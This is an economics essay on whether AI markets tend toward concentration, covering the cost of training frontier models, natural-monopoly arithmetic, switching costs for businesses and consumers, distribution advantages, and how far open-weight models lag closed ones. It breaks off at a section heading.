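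## What it costs to enter, from a website to a frontier model

Newcomers could overtake the web's early leaders partly because they could afford to enter the market. In judging whether AI is as open, it is fairer to compare web companies with companies that build AI applications, and the firms that built the internet's infrastructure with developers of frontier models. Comparing a student's website with a frontier model mixes these two layers and makes AI look far less open.

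### Starting a company on the web

Putting up a web page in the 1990s cost very little, because CERN had given the software away. A company that hoped for many customers had to spend much more. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's list of what it needed: servers from Sun, networking equipment from Cisco, databases from Oracle and storage from EMC. Founders had to buy enough of this for a large audience before they knew whether they would have one.

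In 2006, Amazon opened its cloud service, Amazon Web Services, to outside developers. Start-ups could now rent a little hardware and add more as customers arrived. Andreessen estimated that new companies paid 100 to 1,000 times less per unit of computing, storage and networking.

Ewens and colleagues compared start-ups in the sectors that benefited most from the cloud, such as social networks and online shops, with start-ups in other sectors, before and after Amazon launched its cloud service. In the sectors that benefited most, the first round of venture funding fell by 20% on average. That is much less than one might expect from Andreessen's figures, probably because founders still had to pay for more than hardware, including engineers. The amount raised is also only a rough measure of what it cost to launch a start-up.

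Companies that survived for three years or more raised as much in total as they would have before the cloud. Renting servers costs more per unit than owning them. Dropbox stored its customers' files on Amazon's servers from 2007, then moved to its own hardware once it was large enough. The cloud therefore made it cheaper to test an idea, but not to run a successful business at scale.

Investors responded by making nearly twice as many first investments a year in these sectors. They backed younger and less experienced founders, and more of the companies failed. Companies that raised a second round gained more in value than before, which Ewens and colleagues take as a sign that investors were funding more long shots.

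Labovitz and colleagues found traffic concentrating in fewer networks during these same years. Cheap entry brought more attempts but didn't prevent consolidation. The eventual winners also didn't need the cloud to get started, since Google and Facebook both existed before 2006. The internet's history therefore doesn't support a simple rule that cheap entry leads to many large firms.

### The matching layers in AI

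A company that builds an AI application can rent a model much as web companies rent servers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that in late 2024 OpenAI charged about $10 per million tokens of text generated by its GPT-4o model. At that price, a trial with 1,000 users who each received 10,000 tokens a month would have cost $100 a month, plus a charge for processing the users' input, far less than the founders' salaries. The paper also reports that people made over 100,000 custom versions of ChatGPT after OpenAI introduced the feature in November 2023.

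Some applications need fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples from one field. This adds a fixed cost for each application, but it costs much less than the original training. A company may already own the right data, such as a healthcare provider's records of past treatments. So entering the application layer of AI costs about as little as entering the web did after 2006, though a successful application will have larger bills.

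A frontier model is more like the fibre cables of the 1990s, or the data centres that the largest web companies later filled with their own servers, than any website. The cost of the cables and data centres didn't keep small companies off the web, because the owners sold access.

AI developers also sell access to their models, so applications can be cheap to build even when the models are expensive. But developers have to keep paying to stay in the model business, because a frontier model usually loses its lead long before a cable would need replacing.

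### What a frontier model costs to train

Published estimates are hard to compare because they count different things. In the table below, the figure for Google's Gemini Ultra comes from Korinek and Vipra and covers only computing costs. Goldstein and Salib describe the upper figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 as speculation, and the lower one comes from the headline of the article they cite for it. The figure for 2026 is the Second Thoughts estimate.

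| Model | Estimated cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Over $100 million | Training, according to OpenAI |
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | $130 million | Computing for the main training |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | Just over $5 million | Training without earlier research, according to DeepSeek |
| GPT-5 (2025) | $500 million to $1 billion | Training, from press reports and speculation |
| A frontier model in mid-2026 | Several billion dollars | Not broken down |

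DeepSeek has also published a cost of just $294,000 for the reasoning model that made it famous in early 2025. The figure covers only teaching an existing model to reason, not the cost of building that model.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives estimates that are easier to compare and cover hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff. It found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). At that rate, costs double every nine or ten months.

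These costs are amortised, meaning they include only the share of the hardware's price that each model's training uses up. A newcomer who buys the chips has to raise the full price first. One who rents avoids this, but has to pay the owner's profit and find an owner with chips to spare.

For GPT-4 and Gemini, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars, while energy made up only 2–6% of the total. Cheap electricity is therefore a small advantage in training compared with access to chips and skilled people. Korinek and Vipra explain that researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, so a newcomer often has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders.

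Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. If the estimate for mid-2026 is right, costs had already passed $1 billion by then. Costs growing 2.4-fold a year from $100 million in 2023 would reach about $1.4 billion in 2026.

Longer projections depend heavily on the growth rate. Korinek and Vipra use a faster rate for spending on compute, 3.09-fold a year, and write that simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. From Gemini Ultra's cost of $130 million in 2023, their rate gives about $350 billion in 2030, compared with about $60 billion at 2.4-fold growth. They expect growth to slow as training takes up a larger share of the economy, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

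A new model doesn't always cost more to train than the last. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 was an exception.

### The final run and the research behind it

Most of these figures cover the final training run, which produces the version a developer releases. Before that run, the developer tests methods on smaller models, generates artificial training data and does basic research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to final runs for models the company released or described between April 2024 and March 2025.

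A separate breakdown, which Epoch AI takes from projections reported by The Information, puts OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research computing. Final runs would then account for an eighth of the total rather than a tenth. Either estimate covers only one company in one year, and other developers may divide their spending differently.

This division between research and final runs helps explain why a follower can spend so much less than a leader. The leader pays for failed experiments as well as successful ones. Epoch AI suggests that a competitor who learns which methods worked could get the same results for a fraction of the cost. If OpenAI's figures were typical, a follower that could skip all the research would save about 90%.

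Followers can't skip all of the leaders' research, because leaders now publish less. Korinek and Vipra write that most developers shared their findings quite freely before ChatGPT, but stopped because of fierce competition. This secrecy makes following more expensive, though distillation and staff moving between companies reduce its effect.

OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on all its compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Some of that pays for answering customers' questions, so it isn't comparable with the $5 billion. A newcomer could train one good model for a small part of the $50 billion, but matching OpenAI's research and its service to hundreds of millions of people would cost tens of billions a year.

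### Working the natural-monopoly test

In the simplest version of the natural-monopoly test, a firm pays a fixed cost F to train a model and a constant marginal cost c for each unit it serves:

C(Q) = F + cQ

In Goldstein and Salib's example, training a model costs $1 billion (F), serving the whole market costs $5 billion (cQ), and revenue is $10 billion. One firm could train a model and serve everyone for $6 billion. Two firms splitting the customers would spend $7 billion, because each has to train its own model. The market passes the formal test for a natural monopoly because one firm can serve it for less than two can.

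Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is a natural monopoly, but by their own numbers in this version, it is one. So is any business with a fixed cost and a constant marginal cost, including an ordinary software company. Their better point is that a second firm adds little waste, raising total costs by a sixth, from 6 to 7. If the two costs were reversed, so that F = 5 and cQ = 1, a second firm would raise total costs from 6 to 11, or by 83%.

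The waste from duplication may not stay small. Under the plans Evans cites, Anthropic would spend $100 billion on training and $80 billion on inference. If two companies shared that demand and each paid for the training, the total would rise from $180 billion to $280 billion, or 56%. Duplication would then cost far more, though customers might still prefer two suppliers because competition could lower prices or improve models.

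A separate calculation shows how many firms the market could support. If prices and total demand stay the same, n firms can all cover their fixed costs as long as

n ≤ (R − cQ) / F

where R is the industry's revenue. With the figures above, n is (10 − 5)/1 = 5. But five competing firms would probably not keep prices where one or two had set them. If prices fell by 20% and customers bought no more than before, revenue would be 8 and only three firms could cover their costs.

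The number of firms the market can support also depends on what counts as a fixed cost. If F is the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on all its research and development compute in 2024, rather than $1 billion for one training run, the market might support only one firm instead of five. This comparison is rough because it mixes figures from different years and followers don't need to spend as much as OpenAI.

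Fixed costs and revenue are both growing, so the number of firms can rise or fall. The table starts with five firms and assumes that fixed costs, F, grow 2.4-fold a year, as Cottier and colleagues found for training. It shows how many firms could cover their costs if R − cQ, the money left after serving customers, grew at different rates.

| Yearly growth in money left after serving customers | Firms now | After two years | After four years |
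|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2-fold | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3-fold | 5 | 7 | 12 |

In the first row, no firm could recover the cost of a frontier model after four years, so in practice developers would slow their spending. The growth rates are only illustrations. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether model costs or expected profits will grow faster, which is still the hardest part of the forecast.

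RAND, an American research institute, published a more formal assessment by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk in 2024. According to an outline in Coggle's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, the study adapted general criteria for a natural monopoly to the way developers make models, then applied them to the market of the time. The criteria include economies of scale, sunk costs, network effects and economies of scope, which arise when a firm can spread one fixed cost over several products. The study also assessed whether the products are homogeneous, meaning customers regard them as the same.

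A general-purpose model has large economies of scope because it can edit an essay, check code and plan a trip. AI models fit the homogeneity criterion less well because they differ in their strengths, so training two of them is less wasteful than laying two identical railway lines.

The outline lists buying compute, acquiring training data, and research and development as fixed costs, and compute for inference as a less significant variable cost. One answer does cost less than a training run, but in Goldstein and Salib's example, all the answers together cost five times as much as training. Goldstein and Salib also object that the RAND study, like Korinek and Vipra's paper, came before DeepSeek's cheap model and the shift to reinforcement learning.

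### Why a bigger market may not add firms

Developers choose how much to spend on a frontier model, which the calculation so far doesn't account for. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why this choice matters. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs are exogenous, meaning that technology sets them. One example is the cost of building the smallest salt works that can produce cheaply. When the market for salt grows, it has room for more salt works.

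Sutton called other sunk costs, such as advertising and research, endogenous because firms decide how much to spend on them. If customers will pay for a better product, a larger market makes each improvement worth more, so the leading firms spend more on quality. Rivals have to match them, settle for customers who want something cheaper, or leave. The market can therefore grow many times over without supporting more leading firms.

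Suppose the money left after serving customers doubles from 5 to 10. If training still costs 1 per firm, that money can cover ten firms instead of five. If the leaders respond by doubling their training budgets to 2, it can still cover only five, and if they triple them, only three.

Sutton's theory sets a lower limit on concentration rather than predicting an exact number of firms. He tested it on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Where firms advertised little, larger markets tended to be less concentrated, but where they advertised heavily, concentration stayed high even in large markets.

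AI fits the theory if extra spending improves models in ways that most customers notice, and if enough of those customers are willing to pay more or switch. The first condition seems likely to hold as long as more compute keeps improving models at most tasks. The second is less certain, because many people may be satisfied with last year's models.

The theory also implies that developers spend billions on training partly because they expect AI to earn a great deal. If those expectations fell, they would probably spend less, and staying at the frontier would become cheaper. The cost of entry is therefore partly a result of the market's success, unlike the cost of laying a cable across an ocean.

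Korinek and Vipra reach a similar conclusion without using Sutton's theory. They write that the number of developers a market of a given size can support is "shrinking fast" as frontier models become more expensive. They think this helped cause the 2024 deals in which larger companies absorbed much of Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai. Microsoft, for example, hired most of Inflection's staff and paid $650 million for a licence.

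The market became more competitive while Korinek and Vipra were writing, however. In their first draft, from September 2023, GPT-4 had a large lead, and Brookings's summary of that draft describes several forces pushing towards natural monopoly. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking. Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they take as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. That condition is hard to meet, but it implies that money was a larger barrier than secret knowledge.

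OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months. Korinek and Vipra compare the rivalry between AI developers to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical products undercut one another until the price equals marginal cost. At that price, no developer recovers the cost of training. Unless investors keep covering the losses, either the products will become more distinct or some firms will leave the market.

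They see a precedent in the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered and lost money for years in the hope of dominating, until only one or a few survived and could charge monopoly prices. Large economies of scale and users' reluctance to switch could produce the same result in AI, although network effects are much weaker there. On this view, the hope of becoming a monopolist is one reason so many companies enter.

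AI could also lower the leader's own costs. A developer with better internal models than its rivals can use them to write code and speed up work on the next model. Korinek and Vipra think this could widen a lead until one company dominates, unless further progress becomes difficult too quickly. The frequent changes of leader since 2024 suggest no company had gained a decisive advantage this way by 2026.

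### The cost of serving each user

A web server can send the same stored page to a million people at very little cost per copy, but an AI model has to calculate each answer anew, token by token, on expensive chips. Korinek and Vipra report an estimate that OpenAI's price of $10 per million tokens for GPT-4o was close to what it cost the company to generate them. On that estimate, a 1,000-token answer cost about one cent, and a billion such answers cost about $10 million.

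This marginal cost weakens the advantage of size. If a firm with F = 1 and cQ = 5 doubles its customers, its total cost rises from 6 to 11, so its average cost per customer falls by only 8%. If the costs were F = 5 and cQ = 1, as they might be for a website, the total would rise from 6 to 7 and the average would fall by 42%. So if a large AI company and a smaller one pay the same for computing, the large one has less room to undercut its rival than a large website did.

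AI companies often won't pay the same amount to serve their customers. In the example, a company that serves customers for 20% less saves $1 billion, as much as an entire training run costs. Google's own chips may give it such an advantage, while a developer that rents computing also pays the cloud company's profit margin. The marginal cost of serving AI therefore makes size less important but gives more influence to whoever owns cheap computing.

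Web platforms could add millions of free users for very little and sell advertising later, but an AI company has to pay for every conversation in the meantime. A successful AI start-up may therefore need more money the faster it grows, which favours companies with profits from other businesses. Web companies with a lot of video had some of this problem too, since each viewing used up capacity.

An index of language-model prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving every year, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. But the OECD also points out that cheaper tokens don't guarantee cheaper use. An agent, a program that carries out a long task by calling on a model repeatedly, uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question. If the price per token falls by 80% but a task uses ten times as many tokens,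 the task costs twice as much.

The supply of chips limits how many people any company can serve. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents on frontier models at once. With efficient open models, they could run billions. The simple cost formula assumes that a firm can serve each additional customer at the same cost c, but when chips are scarce, c rises as the firm grows. A second supplier with its own chips, or with a model that needs less memory, may then serve the next customer more cheaply than the leader, even after paying for its own training.

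## Whether AI locks users in as the platforms did

A company that can afford to train a good model still has to win customers from established competitors. For internet companies, this was often harder than building the product. Google had plenty of money, engineers and users when it launched the social network Google+ in 2011, but few people used it, and Google closed the consumer version in 2019.

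Several things kept people on the internet's platforms. Their friends were there, or the buyers and sellers they dealt with. Some services improved by learning from their users. Leaving took time and could mean losing data, and many phones and browsers came with a service already selected. AI could share some of these features but not others.

### Friends, buyers and sellers

A better social network is of little use to someone until their friends move there too. AI models have no network effect of this kind, as Evans points out, though they have some small ones. People write more guides to the most popular assistant, and colleagues may want to share projects in one app. But a company of 50 people can agree to change assistants far more easily than a billion people can agree to leave Facebook.

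In a two-sided market, each side joins because the other is there. Sellers list goods on Amazon because buyers shop there, and buyers shop there partly because it has so many sellers. OpenAI tried to create a market like this with its GPT store, where people could offer customised versions of ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapur describe the store as unsuccessful, and they think Anthropic's plugins for Claude are too thin to keep customers from leaving.

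OpenRouter has done better, but its marketplace makes it easier to leave a model developer. Programmers connect their software to OpenRouter once and can then use any model it lists. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues counted 651 models from 85 developers there in December 2025, up from 253 models from 43 developers in January. Any network effect here would benefit OpenRouter, which charges a fee of about 5%, rather than the model developers.

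### What Vipra and Korinek expected in 2023

In a Brookings working paper from September 2023, the first draft of *Concentrating Intelligence*, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek compared platforms with foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many uses). They saw both as infrastructure for other businesses. The main difference was that a platform connects people in a marketplace, whereas a model does some of the work itself and doesn't need two groups of users. They considered network effects minor compared with economies of scale.

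They also expected AI customers to keep more of their own data than sellers on the platforms do. Amazon can see what the sellers on its site sell, and critics have accused it of using that information to compete with them. A shoe manufacturer that adapts a model to its business already owns the relevant records, so the model's developer would find it harder to replace the manufacturer.

But Vipra and Korinek warned that models could acquire the platforms' advantages by connecting to many other services or by merging with an existing platform. Several of their expectations can now be compared with events:

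| Expectation in 2023 | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models could become platforms by connecting to other services | OpenAI's store failed, but agents now work inside customers' software |
| Large technology companies would add models to their platforms | Google has put Gemini into Search, Gmail, Docs and Android |
| Early leaders would have to spend heavily on products and distribution to stay ahead | ChatGPT still has the most users, but its share has fallen |
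| Simulated environments and generated data could replace some scarce human data | Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning in environments they build |

Their forecast that the frontier would tend towards monopoly was based mainly on the cost of training, so weak network effects don't count against it.

### What a company can learn from its users

A click on a search result suggests that the page looked useful, so the search engine can rank it higher for the next person. Conversations with a chatbot are harder to learn from, but developers can collect users' ratings, train a second model to predict them, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. They can also read the logs to find out what people want and where the chatbot fails.

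More users give a company more of this information, but the benefit shrinks quickly for common requests. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of people, p, prefer one style of answer to another. With n independent ratings, the standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be off, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If opinion is evenly split, 10,000 ratings give a standard error of half a percentage point, and a million ratings reduce it to a twentieth of a point. A rival with a hundredth of the users would know almost as much for practical purposes. Having more users matters more for rare requests. If a question comes up once in a million conversations, a company with a billion conversations has about 1,000 examples, while one with ten million has about ten.

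Goldstein and Salib argue that having many users is less of an advantage when models train in environments that engineers build, because the engineers can supply the problems and the means of checking answers. Vipra and Korinek had noticed early forms of this, including self-play, in which a model improves by interacting with itself, and pointed out that these methods need more compute. A newcomer may therefore find it easier to do without many users but even harder to get enough compute.

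Agents could also make customer data valuable again. When an agent repairs a company's software, the record can contain the fault, every step the agent took, and whether the repair passed the company's tests. Those are the parts of a good training environment, and a developer without customers would have to build or buy them. Narayanan and Kapur call this loop between customers and training "as-yet-unrealized", because businesses have been reluctant to let AI developers train on such material.

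They think one willing customer in each industry could be enough to start the loop. That might be true, but one customer wouldn't be enough for a lasting advantage. If one bank lets Anthropic learn from its agents' work, OpenAI can make a deal with another. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from an economics consultancy, concludes that the data loops that worried regulators in search and social media seem largely absent from generative AI.

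### How easily businesses switch

Programmers who use OpenRouter can change models without connecting to a new supplier, so they should be among the easiest customers to lose. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked the daily use of 249 models there from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once as customers moved to the new model, but use of rival models did not obviously drop.

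Claude 3.7 also stayed more popular than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini was cheaper ($1.25 per million tokens against $3) and scored higher on a coding test (72.9% against 60.4%). Fradkin can't tell whether customers preferred Claude for qualities that tests miss, for its brand, or because programmers had designed their tools around it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the first available version of Gemini was free but had usage limits.

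Over a longer period, customers' preferences changed a great deal. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's passed 40% by mid-year, and xAI took share from both in late August, according to Demirer and colleagues. The ten leading models in December had about 60% of usage, and none of them existed in February. Some of this change probably came from new customers, because OpenRouter was growing fast.

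Demirer and colleagues also compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. They estimated that a host charging 10% less got about 11% more use. If customers always chose the cheapest supplier of an identical model, a host could win nearly all of them by slightly undercutting the others. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, which explains some of why the response was smaller, and OpenRouter's software sometimes chooses the host for the customer. Still, the result suggests that price competition is milder than Narayanan and Kapur assume when they describe models as undifferentiated and switching costs as minimal.

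Using several competing suppliers at once, which economists call multi-homing, makes it easier to leave any of them. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of those firms did over 90% of their work with a single model, and Demirer and colleagues interpret this to mean that the firms were only experimenting with the others.

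These figures count models, not suppliers. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI, so a firm that used two of them counted as multi-homing even if it depended entirely on OpenAI. A firm that used one OpenAI model on Azure and Claude through Amazon counted as using only one model. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, and one was partly employed by Amazon. *Contested Ground* gives more direct evidence that businesses use several suppliers, and attributes this to bad memories of lock-in with earlier technologies.

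*State of AI* (2026), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, grouped customers by the month they started using a model and counted how many were still active later. Most groups shrank quickly. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it in the fifth month, a much larger share than in later groups. According to the study, the first model able to do a difficult job keeps the customers who needed that job done, because they build their software around that model.

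That explanation is plausible, but it came only after the study had identified the loyal groups. Measuring each model separately also understates loyalty to its developer, since a customer who moves from one version of Claude to the next counts as having left. Some DeepSeek users left and returned a few months later, which suggests that switching in either direction was easy for them.

Even a modest switching cost can hold a business if the benefit of moving doesn't last. A customer should switch only if

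g × T > S

where g is the monthly gain, T is the number of months it lasts, and S is the cost of moving. If a rival would save a business $2,000 a month and moving would cost $30,000, the saving has to last more than 15 months. Evans puts the gap between frontier models at six to nine months, so the current supplier may catch up first. Frequent changes of leader are therefore a reason for customers with high switching costs to stay where they are, although customers who can move for free will benefit from every change.

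### How easily consumers switch

For people who pay for an assistant, card payments are better evidence than surveys. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that customers often switched or cancelled, based on a study of American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI by the economists Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao. Only 2.9% of the consumers in the study's main data paid any of the four companies in April 2026, so the finding may not apply to the much larger number who use free versions.

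ChatGPT, the leading AI app, seems to lose the smallest share of its users. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* uses data from Apptopia, which tracks app use, to put churn (the proportion of users who stop using an app) at 25% for ChatGPT and 36% for both Claude and Grok. ChatGPT's lower churn could reflect lock-in, or people could simply find it more useful. Its share of daily users in the United States still fell from 57% to 42% in six months.

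ChatGPT's worldwide share was 46.4% in May 2026, compared with 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, according to Sensor Tower data in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution*. ChatGPT had 1.11 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million, which matches those shares if the total is about 2.4 billion. Sensor Tower seems to have reached that total by adding up every assistant's users, so a person who used two assistants counted twice. ChatGPT's share could therefore fall without anyone leaving it. The data show that rivals can attract users, which would have been much harder if ChatGPT had a network effect like Facebook's, but they don't measure how many people switched.

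PYMNTS's *Data Shows Consumers Are Locking in Their AI Habits Early* (2026) argues that most people start with one assistant and stop there. In its survey of 840 Americans who had used a dedicated AI platform, 83% had used ChatGPT, 48% Gemini and 30% Microsoft's Copilot. Those percentages add up to 161, so at least three in ten respondents had used more than one. The rest may have used only one, but the figures count any use at all, so they can't show whether people formed a habit.

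Users may be forming habits anyway. MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026) reported in September that many consumers had begun to settle into routines with a preferred chatbot. People can stay with a product for years out of habit, even if leaving would take no money or effort.

### Memory, agents and company systems

Memory is the newest reason for a consumer to stay with one assistant. In a typical design, the app saves notes about the user and parts of earlier conversations, then adds the relevant ones to the text it sends to the model. Another company's model could read the same notes, so memory is easier to move than a social network; someone leaving Facebook can take their photos, but their friends don't move to the new service with them. The app's owner still decides what users can export and in what form, and someone with years of notes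 may not want to start again.

Businesses accumulate much more. Narayanan and Kapur list document collections, search indexes, instructions for particular tasks, tests and whole working procedures. A company might replace the model in an afternoon but spend months rebuilding everything around it.

However, AI developers may not be the ones who benefit from this lock-in. Much of a company's data sits in systems from Salesforce, Workday and SAP, which AI developers can't easily reach. A developer could get around this by controlling the software that gives agents their tasks and connects them to other programs. If open standards make that software easy to replace, its owner will have little hold over customers.

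The need for trust also makes it harder to replace an agent that has access to someone's email, calendar or bank account. Granting a new agent the same permissions may take only minutes, but the user has to trust it not to make serious mistakes. That favours companies with an established reputation, even if a newcomer's agent is just as reliable.

In the most extreme case, a business would employ agents as "digital workers". Narayanan and Kapur suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first major product of this kind. An agent that works with every team would learn things nobody had written down, such as whose approval a project really needs. A company also loses such knowledge when people resign, but they usually leave one at a time, while changing the supplier of all its agents could remove the knowledge from every team at once. Narayanan and Kapur consider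 digital workers the most speculative of the developers' plans, and expect businesses to resist them because the lock-in would be so strong.

Suppliers can also lock customers in by contract, through multi-year agreements or discounts for committing to a level of spending. Large customers employ experienced buyers who can ask, before signing, for the right to move their data. Smaller customers may have less bargaining power.

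Some users become attached to a model's personality. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, enough of them protested that the company brought it back. But they were attached to that one model, so they had less reason to stay with OpenAI once the company retired it.

### Defaults, bundling and distribution

Many people think distribution will decide the market now that several companies have good models. EMARKETER argues that ChatGPT's rivals can reach people through search, office software, phones and shops on a scale OpenAI can't match. Bundling also hides the assistant's price, because a business that gets Copilot with Microsoft's office software or Gemini with Google's sees no extra charge for it. A separate developer has to persuade that business to pay a new bill.

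Sensor Tower's figures suggest that defaults help. Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market* reports that about 81% of Gemini's users are on Android, compared with 70% of ChatGPT's. If those percentages apply to all monthly users, ChatGPT has about 1.4 times as many users as Gemini on Android and about 2.6 times as many on other devices. Some of that difference may come from who buys Android phones and where they live, rather than from Google's control of the software.

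Gemini's monthly users also rose by more than 800% in a year on Apple's iOS, where Google has no such control. Claude went from 60 million monthly users in December 2025 to 245 million in May 2026, although Anthropic owns no phone system, search engine or office suite. Sensor Tower's Seema Shah linked that growth to demand from professionals, researchers and programmers. Despite Microsoft's distribution, Copilot stayed at about 10% of daily users in the United States over the six months that Apptopia measured.

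Programmers have been especially willing to look beyond the AI tools sold by companies they already use. Microsoft owns GitHub, where many of them store their code, and sells GitHub Copilot to help them write it. Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code each took a roughly equal share of the market for AI coding tools, and the three together hold over 70%, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*. Cursor had built its product largely on Anthropic's models, so Anthropic was competing with one of its best customers. Owning GitHub didn't protect Microsoft from new rivals, but depending on a competitor's models could still become a problem for Cursor.

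Having more users doesn't guarantee more revenue. In December 2025 Gemini had about 25 times as many mobile users as Claude, but Claude earned 61% more from mobile, according to *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026). Google can afford to give an assistant away to protect its search business, so low mobile revenue doesn't mean its strategy is failing.

The strongest objection to the distribution argument is that OpenAI reached the mass market with a chatbot before Google did, even though Google already had Search, Chrome and Android. ChatGPT still had far more monthly users than Gemini in May 2026. But Google had no comparable public chatbot when ChatGPT launched. The next company to enter the market will have to persuade people to install its assistant on phones that already have Gemini.

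## How fast open models spread, and how much control they disperse

A developer that can't match Google's distribution can publish its model's weights and let other companies find customers. How much control this disperses depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones and on who can afford to run them.

### Measuring the lag

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models reached a given level of ability an average of four months after closed models, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the open model with the highest score so far and measured its lag from the last date when the best model available was not clearly better. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

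The estimated lag depends on what counts as "clearly better". Every score is an estimate, so the researchers recalculated the index many times from randomly redrawn test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations, a generous test. Requiring the open model's central score to be higher would raise the lag to six months. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. That was above the 150.0 of GPT-5, from August 2025, but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November.

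The gap in points supports the longer figure. The index has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so four months of progress is about 5 points. The best open model trailed by 8 points on average (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), or six to seven months of progress at that rate. Open models therefore took roughly four months to become hard to distinguish from a former leader, and about two more to equal it.

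The lag also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Raschka (2026) shows this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, its lag had grown to 93 days.

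If each new leading open model starts L days behind the frontier and leads for D days, the average lag is L + D/2. With L = 64 and a new leader every 100 days, the average is 114 days. News reports tend to appear on release day, when open models are closer to the frontier than usual. Release-day lags show no steady trend. Raschka puts them at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

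Government testers have found longer lags on some work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models across several fields, while Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has concentrated on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models four months older. On the long attack, it matched only a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer simulated networks.

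Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) each give a later estimate. Epoch AI's includes an index of hacking ability, and Mozilla's compares the length of task that models can complete. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models.

| Source | Open model or period | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
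| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | To September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
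| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

How far an open model appears to lag behind closed ones can depend as much on the test as on the model. AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on its short hacking tasks, while CAISI's overall estimate was eight months. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, perhaps because open-model developers focus more on public tests. That would make most published estimates of the lag too short.

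Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. But each trend is based on few models, and open models that learn from closed models' outputs would probably improve more slowly as they caught up.

### Who can run Kimi K3

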